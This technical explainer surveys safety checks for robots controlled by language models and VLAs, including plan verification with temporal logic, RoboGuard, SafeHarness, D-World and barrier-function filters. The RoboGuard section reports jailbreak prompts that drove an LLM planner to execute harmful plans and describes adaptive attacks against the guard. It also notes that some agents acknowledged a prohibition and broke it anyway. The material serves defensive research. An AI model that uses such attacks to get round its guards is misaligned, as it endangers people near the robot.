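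Their planner then joins each remaining grasp to the stages before and after it, from approach to retreat. If two stages do not connect, it tries another candidate. The system replays the complete motion in a 3D model of the scene and checks for collisions, jumps in the joint motion, and singularities, which are postures in which the hand cannot move in some direction. If the motion passes, the system sends it to the arm. Otherwise, it returns a named failure, such as `TargetUnreachable`, to the planning model, which can retry or ask the user.

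*Auriga*, a harness for manipulation without task-specific training, checks the path before each motion by estimating the clearance between the arms, anything they hold and the declared obstacles. The *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) reports that the robot succeeded in 36 of 50 trials with this path check and 31 of 50 without it. The average score fell from 79.8 to 69.1 when the path check was removed. The only remaining guard against contact was then a check during execution, which stopped the robot 1.20 times per episode. The difference of five successes is small enough to be chance, although it is in the expected direction.

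### The four verdicts

A failed check does not always call for a refusal. Qin and colleagues first check whether the requested capability exists, is registered for the current environment and has the necessary permissions. They then apply policy rules to the actual values in the request. Each rule pairs a condition with one of four verdicts:

- **Allow** fits when every check passes with the values as requested.
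- **Modify** fits when the action is right but a number is too high for the setting. In their fetching example, the layer lets the robot grasp in a space shared with people, but with less force and at a lower speed.
- **Deny** fits when no change of number would make the action acceptable. If the bottle blocks every path to the cup, the harness should refuse and give that reason, so that the model can choose to move the bottle.
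- **Escalate** fits when the harness lacks the information or the authority to decide, as with two red cups or a bottle that belongs to someone else.

Modifying a request avoids another round of planning, which can take many seconds, but it can create new risks. Slowing the robot's approach to the cup doesn't change the action, but a weaker grip might drop a full cup, and a shortened drive leaves the robot somewhere other than where the model's plan assumes. The harness should therefore change only values that are reliably safer when reduced, repeat the checks on the new values, and report them to the model.

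Escalation tries the user's patience, so Thea asks only after the scene record and the cameras have failed to settle the matter, and it stores the answers as standing preferences. It can ask the user to choose between similar objects, confirm a borderline action or give permission to touch something personal. The first stage of Qin and colleagues' design also has a milder option, which is to defer a request that will be valid later, such as a grasp requested while the base is still rolling.

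In 1,000 randomised simulated trials, this framework intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. The other filtering methods tested were equally effective before execution. The trials therefore give no reason to expect a harness with four verdicts to catch more bad requests than one that only allows or denies. The extra verdicts are useful for handling the request afterwards.

### A written rule as a formula

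Some rules concern the order of actions, so the harness has to apply them to a whole plan. Engineers write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The main ones are G for "always", F for "eventually", X for "next" and U for "until", and an exclamation mark means "not". This formula covers the cup and the bottle:

```
(!pick_up(cup_2)) U move_aside(bottle_1)
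```

The formula means that the robot must not pick up the cup until it has moved the bottle aside. To check a plan, a program converts the formula into an automaton, a small machine that changes state as it reads each action. For this formula, three states are enough: waiting, satisfied and broken.

| Step | Plan A | State after it | Plan B | State after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `navigate_to(table)` | Waiting | `navigate_to(table)` | Waiting |
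| 2 | `move_aside(bottle_1)` | Satisfied | `pick_up(cup_2)` | Broken |
| 3 | `pick_up(cup_2)` | Satisfied | `move_aside(bottle_1)` | Broken |

The harness accepts a plan only if it ends in the satisfied state. Plan B has the same three actions as plan A, but it fails because moving the bottle after the violation cannot repair it. A plan that only drives to the table would fail too, because "until" requires the robot to move the bottle eventually.

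That requirement can cause a false veto. The robot could drive to the far side of the table and take the cup from there without going near the bottle, but the formula forbids it. The rule is right only for one side of the table, so it has to be based on the current scene. The formula also covers only the names of the actions, not how the robot carries them out. If the robot topples the bottle while moving it aside, the plan still satisfies the rule.

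### RoboGuard

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a two-stage system designed to check the output of any language-model planner that controls a robot through a list of functions. RoboGuard generates its formulas from the scene.

In the first, a separate language model receives the designer's rules in plain language, a description of the robot's functions and the current scene graph. In the main tests, the rules were to respect privacy, harm no one and avoid hazardous areas. The model reasons through each rule and turns it into formulas about specific places and objects. For example, "avoid hazardous areas" might become `G(!goto(construction_area_1))`. This model never sees the user's request, so a malicious user cannot use the request to manipulate it.

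The second stage, which is conventional software, converts the proposed plan into a sequence of actions and runs it through the automaton, as in the table above. If the plan passes, the robot may carry it out. If it fails, RoboGuard returns the safety formulas instead. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the output always satisfies the formulas, whatever the planner proposes, but their proof does not cover whether the first stage wrote the right formulas.

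The team tested RoboGuard on a wheeled robot with a planner based on GPT-4o, now an old model. They chose seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an emergency exit and driving into a person, and wrote ten versions of a request for each. They tried all 70 requests in three kinds of simulated environment, which gave 210 trials for each attack method.

Only 1.3% of openly harmful requests succeeded, because the planner already refused most of them. The strongest prompts designed to get round these refusals made the robot execute unsafe plans in 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. Attackers who could refine their prompts against the guarded robot succeeded in 2.5% of trials, and in 5.2% when they could also see RoboGuard's internal state. On the physical robot, the strongest prompts succeeded for all 35 harmful requests without RoboGuard and for none with it.

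The remaining failures came from the first stage. In some scenes, for instance, the model had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool. In a separate test in the office building, removing step-by-step reasoning raised the attackers' success rate from 4.3% to 12.8%.

RoboGuard did not block any of the ten harmless tasks. But most of these were requests to find or inspect something, such as counting chairs or checking whether a door was closed, so they are weak evidence of how often it would wrongly block an arm working beside a glass bottle. The check uses fairly little compute, at one model query and about 4,300 tokens.

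### A prohibition in the prompt

RoboGuard's tests involved users who wanted to cause harm. A robot can also cause damage that nobody intends, such as knocking over a bottle. Xu, Shang and colleagues studied this problem in *SAFEHARNESS* (September 2026), using coding agents, which control a robot arm by writing programs. Each task had a goal and an obstacle that the prompt told the agent not to touch.

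The agents recognised the obstacle and restated in their reasoning that they must not touch it, but they usually hit it anyway. In one scene, the agent had to put a carton of orange juice in a basket without touching a wine bottle. It acknowledged the bottle, then sent the gripper along the shortest path to the juice, which ran through the bottle.

SafeHarness adds two checks. The first covers the route through open space:

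1. A vision model draws boxes around the target and the obstacle.
2. The agent proposes a series of waypoints that ends just above the target.
3. A program outside the language model rejects the route if the gripper, or anything it holds, would pass within 12 cm of the obstacle or less than 5 cm above it.
4. The agent proposes another route until one passes.
5. The program repeats the check on each segment just before the arm moves. If the gripper gets stuck more than 3 cm short of a waypoint, the arm stops and the agent plans again from there.

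The agent needs a new route after each grasp, because a gripper holding a cup takes up more space than an empty one.

The second check covers contact, when the gripper descends and closes or opens. This motion has to end at the target, so it cannot make a detour. If the gripper would come within 2 cm of the obstacle, the harness chooses the approach direction farthest from the obstacle. If no direction leaves enough room, the harness turns the gripper so that the fingers open alongside the obstacle rather than towards it.

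Xu and colleagues tested the system on SafeLIBERO, a set of 32 simulated tasks. The obstacle stood beside the target in half of the tasks and on the way to the destination in the other half. They ran each task with ten random seeds, which gave 320 episodes for each version of the system. They counted an episode as a collision if the obstacle moved more than 1 mm. The results below are for GPT-6 Astra.

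| Version | Task completed | Obstacle not moved | Both (safe success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 34.4% | 62.5% | 30.9% |
| Model with stored skills and a VLA | 50.0% | 34.4% | 18.8% |
| The same, with the contact check | 56.9% | 49.4% | 39.4% |
| The same, with the route check | 74.4% | 80.0% | 64.4% |
| The same, with both checks | 81.2% | 91.9% | 78.1% |

The route check alone raised the safe success rate by 45.6 percentage points, the contact check alone raised it by 20.6, and the two together raised it by 59.3. The checks also made the robot more capable, because the agent could find a better route when one was rejected. The collision avoidance rate was well above the 68.9% reported for AEGIS, a system that corrects motion commands while the arm moves.

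The second row of the table shows that ready-made skills raised task completion but nearly halved collision avoidance. The agent had learned the skills in scenes without obstacles and replayed them unchanged. With the same skills, the newer GPT-6 Astra had a lower safe success rate (18.8%) than GPT-5.5 (31.3%).

Xu and colleagues also blame the length of the conversation, because tens of thousands of tokens separate the prohibition from the current step by the time the arm approaches the obstacle. That is plausible, but the experiment does not distinguish this effect from that of the replayed skills. The experiment shows that the prohibition was far from enough, but not whether it helped a little, since the agents had it in every version.

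On a real arm with GPT-5.5, the two checks raised collision avoidance from 45% to 82.5% and task completion from 27.5% to 65%. The robot still hit an obstacle in 7 of 40 trials. The tasks were also simpler in one way than those in a real kitchen, because the instructions identified what to avoid. The cup robot has to avoid everything on the table except the cup.

### Trying the action in simulation

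A path check treats a bottle as a fixed shape, while a physics simulator can predict whether the bottle would tip, slide or fall. *D-World* (Wen and Wang, 2026) puts such a simulation between the planner and a two-armed robot.

One coding agent uses the camera images to write a digital twin of the scene, a program that the simulator can run. The twin includes each object's shape, mass and friction. A second agent tries out motions in the twin and commits the first part of the one it prefers. Wen and Wang call this part a chunk, but it can last up to a minute, much longer than the action chunks of a VLA. The second agent must also state what it expects the motion to do, including which objects it will affect.

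The harness then simulates the chunk, starting from the robot's measured position. It lets the robot move only if the motion stays within the robot's limits and the simulated result matches the stated expectations. For the cup, the expectations might be that it rises with the gripper and the bottle stays where it is. If the harness refuses the chunk, the planner has two attempts to repair the plan. If both fail, the robot does nothing in that round, and the run ends after two such rounds in a row.

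After each chunk, the planner compares the robot's measurements with the prediction and may propose a correction to the twin. The harness replays the latest chunk with the proposed correction and rejects the correction if any measured error grows by more than a set tolerance.

In one test, the robot had to lift a slice of bread from a rack. In the twin, the bread rose with the gripper, so the motion passed the check, but the real bread stayed in the rack. The planner reduced the bread's thickness in the twin from 20 to 12 mm. The replay then reproduced the slip, and the error in the bread's position, measured by the depth cameras, fell from 201 to 11 mm. The harness accepted the change, and the robot tried another grasp.

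This level of checking is slow. In a task with a towel, the planner took 3 to 6 minutes per call and rebuilding the twin took about 20 minutes, while the robot moved for only seconds at a time. Wen and Wang therefore limit D-World to tasks in which nothing moves quickly. They present individual cases and have not yet run a systematic comparison with other methods, so it is unknown how many accidents the gate prevents.

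The gate's design also has two weaknesses. First, the planner writes the expectations, so the gate does not check any condition the planner leaves out. A harness could add fixed conditions of its own, such as the bottle staying upright. Second, the gate simulates only one version of the scene, using the best estimate of each quantity. The planner can test a motion with several plausible values for friction or thickness, but the gate does not require it to.

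### A field case on Mars

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used a simulation check in December 2025, when the Perseverance rover made the first AI-planned drives on another planet. Anthropic's Claude analyzed images taken from orbit, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and wrote the route as waypoints in the rover's command language. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth could have corrected the rover during a drive.

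Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through JPL's digital twin of the rover. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), they verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables to ensure the instructions were compatible with the flight software. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later.

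People also reviewed the plans and made minor changes. In one narrow corridor, they divided the route more finely because they had ground-level images, which Claude had not seen, that showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly. A simulation that used only the planner's data could not have included that detail. The rover also has its own navigation system, which steers around obstacles between waypoints.

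Neither account gives the number of faults the simulation found, and two successful drives are too few to show how reliable the process is. Conditions also favoured the check, because JPL had time to simulate and review each drive and the rocks were unlikely to move before the rover reached them. The cup robot has only seconds to check an action, and someone may pick up the bottle in that time.

### How a passed check can fail

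The "pick up" contract allows 20 seconds for the motion, so a hand may enter a path that was clear at the start. Checking shorter stretches of motion reduces this risk, which is why SafeHarness checks each segment before it runs and D-World restarts its simulation from the latest measured position. Neither check covers changes that happen after a stretch has begun.

The robot's record may also omit something that has been in the scene all along. When Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard with a request to collide with a person, the record initially contained no people. RoboGuard therefore had no formula about people and allowed the robot to explore. It generated such a formula after the robot found the person. That was early enough for a rover crossing a room, but it might be too late for an arm already moving towards an undetected hand.

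The shapes in the record are approximate too. Hong and colleagues represent objects as simple cylinders. They calibrated their camera's position to within a centimetre and its angle to within one or two degrees. A two-degree error shifts the measured position of an object one metre from the camera by about 3.5 cm. The position error can add another centimetre, for a total of almost the full 5 cm clearance in the cup contract. Glass can add further error, because depth cameras often measure the surface behind it.

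Engineers can enlarge each box by the expected error, but every added centimetre makes the check reject more safe actions. With SafeHarness's limit of 12 cm, a bottle 8 cm from the cup would rule out any low approach. The gripper would have to come in from above, and the contact check would have to cover the final descent.

Most of these checks do not cover contact forces. Hong and colleagues' system verifies that the arm can tilt a jug without hitting anything, but it does not predict where the water will go. D-World simulates contact, but its gate sets no limit on the force. Even when the path to a thin paper cup is clear, the gripper can crush the cup by closing too hard, so the robot has to limit the force while the fingers are closing.

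## Correcting motion commands while the robot moves

A safety filter checks every motion command just before the controller carries it out, typically 20 to 150 times a second, and makes the smallest correction needed. This lets it respond to changes that a check made before the motion cannot cover, such as a hand reaching across the table halfway through. Most filters that roboticists now attach to vision-language-action models (VLAs) use a control barrier function to decide which commands are acceptable.

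### A speed limit that falls with distance

To build such a filter, an engineer chooses a function h of the robot's state x. The states with h(x) ≥ 0 make up the safe set. For the cup robot, h can be the distance from the gripper to the bottle minus a margin of 0.05 m. When the gripper is 0.20 m from the bottle, h is 0.15 m. At 0.05 m, h is zero and the gripper is at the edge of the safe set.

Checking that h is still positive is not enough. A gripper 1 cm from the edge and moving at 0.50 m/s would pass that test and cross the edge 20 milliseconds later. The filter therefore limits how fast h may fall:

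```
rate of change of h  ≥  −α × h
```

The engineer also chooses α, a positive number with the unit "per second". Far from the bottle, h may fall quickly, but the permitted rate shrinks with h and reaches zero when h does. If the gripper heads straight for a stationary bottle, h falls at the approach speed, so the condition limits that speed to α × h. The table uses α = 2 per second and a VLA that keeps commanding 0.50 m/s towards the bottle.

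| Distance to bottle | h | Speed limit | Command after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 m | 0.35 m | 0.70 m/s | 0.50 m/s, unchanged |
| 0.20 m | 0.15 m | 0.30 m/s | 0.30 m/s |
| 0.08 m | 0.03 m | 0.06 m/s | 0.06 m/s |
| 0.05 m | 0 | 0 | Stop |
| 0.03 m | −0.02 m | −0.04 m/s | Back away at 0.04 m/s |

Under this rule, h can fall no faster than an exponential decay. If h starts at 0.15 m, it is still at least 0.055 m after half a second and 0.020 m after one second, and it never reaches zero. A larger α lets the arm keep its speed for longer and then brake harder. With α = 10, the filter would not change the 0.50 m/s command until the gripper was 0.10 m from the bottle.

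Real commands also have a direction. If `u_vla` is the velocity that the VLA requests and `n` is the direction from the gripper to the bottle, the filter looks for the velocity `u` that solves a small optimisation problem:

```
minimise    |u − u_vla|²
subject to  n · u  ≤  α × h
```

The term `n · u` is the part of the velocity that points at the bottle. Suppose the gripper is 0.20 m away and the VLA commands 0.40 m/s towards the bottle and 0.30 m/s sideways. The filter reduces the speed towards the bottle to 0.30 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the gripper still moves past the bottle. Each additional obstacle adds a constraint. Problems of this form are called quadratic programs, and a computer can solve a small one in a millisecond or two.

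### What the guarantee assumes

If the condition holds at every moment, a robot that starts in the safe set stays there. The proof does not depend on how the VLA chose its commands, so engineers can put the filter around a model that nobody knows how to verify. It does depend on several other things, which Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, and Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, set out:

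- The robot starts in the safe set.
- The filter has the right positions and shapes for the robot and the obstacles, or errs by making the obstacles too large.
- The arm follows the corrected velocity closely.
- At least one command within the arm's limits satisfies every constraint.
- The filter acts continuously, and its calculation includes the motion of the obstacles.

No real robot meets all of these exactly. Suppose the distance measurement reaches the filter 100 ms late. At 0.30 m/s the gripper moves 3 cm in that time, so it is 0.17 m from the bottle while the filter is still using 0.20 m. The right limit would be 0.24 m/s, but the filter allows 0.30 m/s. With α = 2 and a stationary bottle, the gripper still stays outside the margin. The error shrinks as the arm slows on its approach. At 0.06 m/s the gripper moves only 6 mm in 100 ms.

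With a higher α, the same delay can carry the gripper past the edge of the safe set. At α = 10 and an approach speed of 0.50 m/s, the gripper is already at that edge when the filter begins to slow it, and it travels another 2.5 cm before reversing, which uses up half the margin.

A perception error, unlike the error from a delay, does not shrink as the arm slows. If the position estimate puts the bottle 3 cm too far away, the gripper would stop 2 cm from the glass instead of 5 cm. The delay adds another 2.5 cm, so the gripper hits the bottle. An error of 3 cm in the other direction would stop the gripper 8 cm away, and the filter would make a false veto if the robot had to reach a cup closer to the bottle than that.

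If the bottle slides towards the gripper at 0.10 m/s, h falls even when the arm is still. At a distance of 0.08 m, a filter that accounts for this motion makes the gripper retreat at 0.04 m/s, while one that ignores it lets the gripper advance at 0.06 m/s.

In Agarwal's simulated tests, the median error in an obstacle's estimated centre was 2.1 cm when the obstacle stood still and almost 5 cm when the system had to track a moving one. Agarwal also shifted the estimate on purpose. The filter kept 92% of its reduction in collisions with a shift of 2.5 cm and 73% with a shift of 5 cm. The protection weakened gradually as the error grew, probably because the simple shapes around the gripper and the obstacle include some spare room. Agarwal therefore treats the fall in collisions as an experimental result and claims no guarantee for the deployed system.

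### What changes with a VLA

Control engineers developed these filters for controllers that issue one command at a time, but a VLA outputs an action chunk, which is a sequence of commands. Most of the experiments discussed here use π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, which typically outputs chunks of ten commands in these tests. At 20 commands a second, each chunk covers half a second of motion based on a single set of images.

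The filter can still correct each command against the latest measured position of the arm, but the VLA gets no information about the corrections until it computes the next chunk. The later commands in the chunk were meant for a gripper that had followed the earlier ones exactly. Wilkinson and colleagues reduce this mismatch by treating the chunk as a path to follow rather than a list of velocities. After a detour, their filter steers the gripper back towards the path as far as the constraints allow. It runs at 150 Hz on the real robot.

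The other change is that the harness has to find obstacles in images. A classical filter starts from known obstacle positions and shapes, but a VLA takes in pixels and doesn't output object positions, so the harness needs its own perception to compute h. The harness also has to decide which objects count as obstacles, since the gripper must be free to touch the cup.

Developers could instead try to train the VLA to avoid collisions. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark and 19,664 collision-free demonstrations for this purpose. Xu and colleagues cite its finding that ten times as many demonstrations lowered the collision rate by less than three percentage points.

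### AEGIS

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, describe AEGIS, which they present as the first system to combine control barrier functions with a VLA. It needs no retraining and works as follows:

1. At the start of a task, a vision-language model reads the instruction and a camera image. It names the one object most likely to get in the way, such as "red milk carton".
2. An object detector finds the named object in the image and draws a box around it.
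3. Depth measurements from two viewpoints turn the box into a cloud of 3D points. A program discards the farthest 20% as probable noise and keeps the largest cluster.
4. The program fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the remaining points. The gripper has a fixed ellipsoid of its own.
5. For each command, the filter computes the gap between the two ellipsoids, which serves as h, and solves the quadratic program with α = 10.

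The last step takes about 0.36 ms, less than 2% of the control cycle. Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if the ellipsoids fully enclose both.

They also created the SafeLIBERO benchmark and ran 1,600 simulated episodes on it. Xu and colleagues later used it to test SafeHarness. The unfiltered π0.5 avoided collisions in 17.1% of episodes and AEGIS in 68.9%. With AEGIS, average task success also rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because an unfiltered arm often knocks over an obstacle that then hides the target.

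Hu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining collisions to perception. Sometimes the vision-language model named the wrong object, or the detector got the object's position wrong. At other times, the program discarded points that belonged to the obstacle, which made the ellipsoid too small and broke the assumption behind the proof. The forearm and elbow also caused collisions, because AEGIS guards only the gripper. For tests on a real arm, they show videos of successful avoidance but give no success rates.

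The simulated result held up when others ran the system. AEGIS avoided collisions in about 69% of episodes in Agarwal's test on the same benchmark and in 73% in a test by Wilkinson and colleagues, who gave it the correct obstacle names. Both tests also measured the safe success rate, which is how often the VLA completes the task without a collision. Even with the filter, this was only 50% in Agarwal's test and 54% in Wilkinson's.

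AEGIS did worst on the suite of tasks with two goals, such as putting two items in a basket. Collision avoidance there rose from 16.5% to 59.8%, but task success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Xu and colleagues, who include these figures in their September 2026 comparison, point out that the filter can block a motion but cannot propose a better one. The robot loses some progress with each intervention, and a task with two goals tends to need more interventions. But when Hu and colleagues restricted the VLA and the filter to moving the gripper without rotating it, AEGIS raised success on the same suite from 35.8% to 43.8%.

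### Why the nearest safe command can leave the robot stuck

Suppose the cup is directly behind the bottle, and the VLA commands 0.50 m/s straight ahead. When the gripper is 0.08 m from the bottle, the filter cuts this to 0.06 m/s. The constraint would also allow 0.06 m/s forward combined with 0.30 m/s sideways, which would start moving the gripper around the bottle. But that velocity differs from the VLA's command by 0.53 m/s, and the slow forward velocity differs by only 0.44 m/s, so the filter always outputs the slow forward one. The gripper creeps up to the margin and stays there, which engineers call a deadlock.

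Even when the gripper gets past the obstacle, the VLA may not recover. Hu and colleagues found that AEGIS can push the arm into positions that were rare in the VLA's training data, such as unusually high above the table, where its commands become erratic. In Agarwal's results on the static tasks, this kind of failure, in which the robot avoids the obstacle but does not finish the task, rose from 1.5% of episodes without a filter to 21.9% with one. Many of those episodes would otherwise have ended in a collision, so they are still an improvement when the obstacle is something fragile, such as a glass bottle.

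Park, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models*, add a detour to the filter's calculation. Their method uses the rest of the chunk to work out where the VLA is heading:

1. Add up the movements in the chunk to predict the gripper's path.
2. If the path enters an enlarged ellipsoid around the obstacle, draw one route to the left and one to the right. Each has a point for entering the detour, a point for leaving it and a point for rejoining the original path.
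3. Score both routes. Clearance and progress raise the score, while extra length and deviation from the VLA's path lower it.
4. Add a term to the optimisation that favours velocities towards the next point on the better route.
5. Remove the term once the gripper has rejoined the path.

The detour must satisfy the barrier condition throughout. In the example above, the new term gives the sideways velocity a lower objective value than the slow forward one.

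The measured gain over AEGIS is small. Average collision avoidance rose from 64.7% to 69.1%, task success from 62.8% to 65.0%, and safe success from 47.2% to 49.7%. The difference in safe success is eight episodes out of 320 (ten for each of 32 tasks) and could be chance. The clearest improvement was on tasks that vary the object to be picked up, where safe success rose from 41% to 55%, but it fell from 74% to 68% on tasks that vary the goal. The method also checks only one chunk ahead, so it may detect a blocked path later than SafeHarness, which plans routes in advance.

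### Correcting a chunk while the model generates it

A filter that corrects one command at a time acts only when the next step would break the condition. In *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026) apply the condition to the whole chunk while the VLA is still producing it.

This works because π0.5 generates its chunks by flow matching. The model starts with random numbers and turns them into ten commands through ten small refinements. After each refinement, a program outside the neural network does the following:

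1. It adds up the current commands to predict the gripper's position at each of the ten coming moments.
2. It computes h for every position. Each value must be at least a tenth of the one before, which is a version of the barrier condition for discrete steps.
3. If any value is too low, it finds the smallest change to the chunk that satisfies all ten conditions.
4. It hands the corrected chunk back to the model for the next refinement.

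The correction can begin several steps before the predicted collision, so the arm detours gently instead of braking hard as it would with a single-step filter. The model can also adjust the rest of the chunk to fit the correction.

On SafeLIBERO, the method avoided collisions in 82.8% of episodes and completed 81.6% of tasks. English and colleagues compare this with 77.9% and 68.1% for AEGIS without gripper rotation. The biggest difference was on the two-goal tasks, where the method succeeded 76.8% of the time and AEGIS 43.8%. This would be expected if corrections after generation push the VLA off course.

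However, the comparison was uneven, because the new method took obstacle positions from the simulator while AEGIS had to find the obstacles in images. Perception caused most of AEGIS's collisions, so the five-point lead in avoidance is weak evidence that the new method avoids obstacles better. The larger lead in task success is more convincing, although part of it may have the same cause. The robot also took longer with the new method, averaging 300 steps per episode against 262.

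The method has two further drawbacks for someone building a harness. It needs access to the model's refinement loop, which a developer calling a closed model over a network does not have. It also applies constraints only while a chunk is being generated, so the arm may then follow that chunk for half a second while a hand moves into its path. Wilkinson and colleagues give this as their reason for enforcing safety on individual commands. A robot could combine the two approaches, using constraints during generation to get smooth detours and a fast filter afterwards to respond to unexpected events.

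### Guarding the whole arm and the object it holds

When a robot arm reaches past a bottle for a cup, its forearm is at least as likely to knock the bottle as its fingers are. VLPSA, a system Wilkinson and colleagues built, guards the whole arm and any object in the gripper against collisions.

The method divides the workspace into small cells and marks the ones that contain something, rather than fitting a shape to each obstacle. It then solves Poisson's equation, a standard equation of physics, to obtain a single function h that covers all the obstacles, whatever their shape. The function is zero on every obstacle surface and rises smoothly in the free space between them, like a rubber sheet pinned down along the obstacles and inflated from below.

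The system places sample points across the arm's surface and gives each point its own barrier constraint. It enlarges every obstacle by the point spacing to protect the gaps between points. When the gripper closes on an object, the system adds points around that object and then treats it as part of the arm.

Wilkinson and colleagues use a grid with 3 cm cells for the whole workspace and 1 cm cells only around the task, because 1 cm cells throughout would be too slow for correcting commands while the robot moves. In a workspace 2.4 m across, this cut the time for one update from 262 ms to 8.5 ms.

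They compared four versions on SafeLIBERO, with 1,600 episodes for each.

| Version | Task completed | Collision avoided | Both (safe success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 49.1% | 23.1% | 18.3% |
| AEGIS (gripper only) | 68.1% | 73.0% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA without the held object | 52.2% | 76.7% | 38.0% |
| VLPSA | 55.5% | 91.2% | 52.1% |

VLPSA had about a third as many collisions as AEGIS, but its safe success rate was no higher, because the robot more often failed to finish its task. In some failures, the VLA kept reaching for an object that the filter would not let it touch. In others, the arm was holding something and needed a longer detour than the VLA could produce. For a robot near glass or people, VLPSA is still the better of the two, since an unfinished task usually does less harm than a collision. Without the extra points for the held object (third row), VLPSA lost most of its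 advantage over AEGIS in avoiding collisions.

Wilkinson and colleagues also ran VLPSA on a real arm, using a VLA they had trained on obstacle-free demonstrations of putting a banana in a bowl. The robot completed the task twice in a row while a person and a ball repeatedly entered its workspace. This test only demonstrated the method and gives no failure rate. The setup used two laser scanners and two stereo cameras, considerably more sensors than the cup robot has.

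Agarwal uses a simpler model of the arm, with five ellipsoids covering the gripper, wrist and forearm but not the elbow or upper arm. On static tasks, guarding the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper reduced collisions from 31.3% to 25.2% of episodes. Task success fell from 65.6% to 61.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### Hazards that move

SafeLIBERO's obstacles stay still unless something hits them, and Cui and colleagues note that the benchmark includes no people. AEGIS locates its obstacle only once, at the start of the task. That is enough for such scenes, but it would not help if someone moved the obstacle during the task.

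Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, added obstacles to SafeLIBERO that move into the robot's way over 1.5 seconds and then stop. Averaged over the four suites, π0.5 collided in 76% of episodes without a filter and in 71% with a filter that used the obstacle's exact starting position but never updated it.

Their own system, KNOWS, updates every object's position at each step and reduced the rate to 27%. Safe success was 56%, compared with 26% for the filter that was never updated. To identify the object the gripper should touch, KNOWS reads the VLA's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the image contributes to the output. The team found that one small component of π0.5 reliably gives the most weight to the object the arm is about to reach. KNOWS treats everything else as an obstacle. If no object clearly stands out, it treats all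 of them as obstacles.

Tracking has drawbacks. On the two-goal tasks with a stationary obstacle in the path, the robot collided in 39.5% of episodes with KNOWS and in 14% with the fixed filter, which was given the obstacle's exact position. Tracking and filtering also take 49.3 ms of each 50 ms control step, which leaves almost no spare time. Reading the attention requires access to the model's internals, as do constraints during generation.

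Agarwal's system needs less computation. It locates the hazard once with a detector and then follows it with optical flow, a method that tracks how small patches of an image shift between frames. One update takes about 3 ms on an ordinary processor. In six simulated conditions, five with a moving hazard and one with a stationary hazard, the system lowered the collision rate from 65.6% to 27.3% and raised safe success from 29.4% to 50.4%. AEGIS, with its fixed estimate, had a collision rate of 35.7% and a safe success rate of 44.9%.

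A small real arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and in 11 of 16 without it. It completed 11 placements with the filter and 13 without. In 6 of 624 simulated episodes, the vision-language model gave a plausible but wrong name for the hazard, and the filter guarded a different object for the whole episode. Such a mistake is easy to miss because it barely changes the overall collision rate.

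The systems differ in what they do when no command satisfies the constraints, for example when objects close in on the gripper from both sides. KNOWS triggers an emergency stop. The current version of Agarwal's system records the problem and carries out the VLA's original command, which removes the protection when the situation is most dangerous. A builder should have the robot stop or switch to a fallback controller instead.

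The hazards in Agarwal's tests moved at 5 cm/s, and a person's hand can easily move ten times as fast. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that no filter of this kind can work once an obstacle exceeds a certain speed, because the map of the scene lags behind the obstacle and the arm cannot retreat fast enough. This is one reason robots near people also need certified speed limits that do not depend on cameras.

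### Hazards that distance does not describe

All these filters define safety as a distance, which misses many household accidents. A robot can spill a full cup without touching anything else, put a heavy pan on a fragile plate, or pull a book from the bottom of a stack.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, train a neural network to recognise unsafe actions from images and a written rule such as "avoid the wine bottle". The method comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory used to work out whether a robot can still avoid failure if it does everything right from now on. This makes it possible to catch a danger before it is visible. For example, a full cup may still be upright but already moving too fast for any braking to prevent a spill.

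The filter uses a network called a critic to score each action that the robot's usual controller proposes. If the score is too low, the filter generates alternatives, some by using a second network trained to stay safe and others by slightly altering the original action. It then picks the closest alternative to the original that passes the critic's check. The same critic can work with different rules, so a user could change the rule without retraining the filter.

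The results are mixed. In one simulated task, the robot had to move a block while avoiding objects named in the rule. Working from images, the filter reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 76% to 46%, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, collisions fell from 84% to 72%, but the share of dirt removed fell from 62% to 6%. The filter did better at making the robot pick up coloured blocks in a prescribed order. The usual controller always reached for the wrong block first, but with the filter, the robot took only correct blocks in 80% of episodes with three blocks.

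The filter responded to the wording of the rule. In the block-moving scenes, the robot touched the object that the usual controller was heading for in 74% of trials when the rule did not mention that object, and in 26% when the rule forbade touching it. For forbidden objects that were not in the filter's training data, the rate doubled to 52%.

None of these tests involved a spill or an unstable stack. Tabbara and colleagues had hoped to use a vision-language model to label situations as safe or unsafe for training the critic. They tested eleven models on images in which the robot either had or had not disturbed a forbidden object. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised only 56.4% of the failures. They therefore trained the critic on distances measured in the simulator, so even the rule about block order was judged by how far the gripper was from the right block.

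## Monitoring execution, cancelling it and handing over control

A safety filter works on one command at a time, so it cannot detect that an arm has been deadlocked for ten seconds or that the VLA has stopped sending commands. After the harness admits a call, a runtime monitor has to follow it until it finishes, and the harness needs a safe way to end it early.

### What to watch during a call

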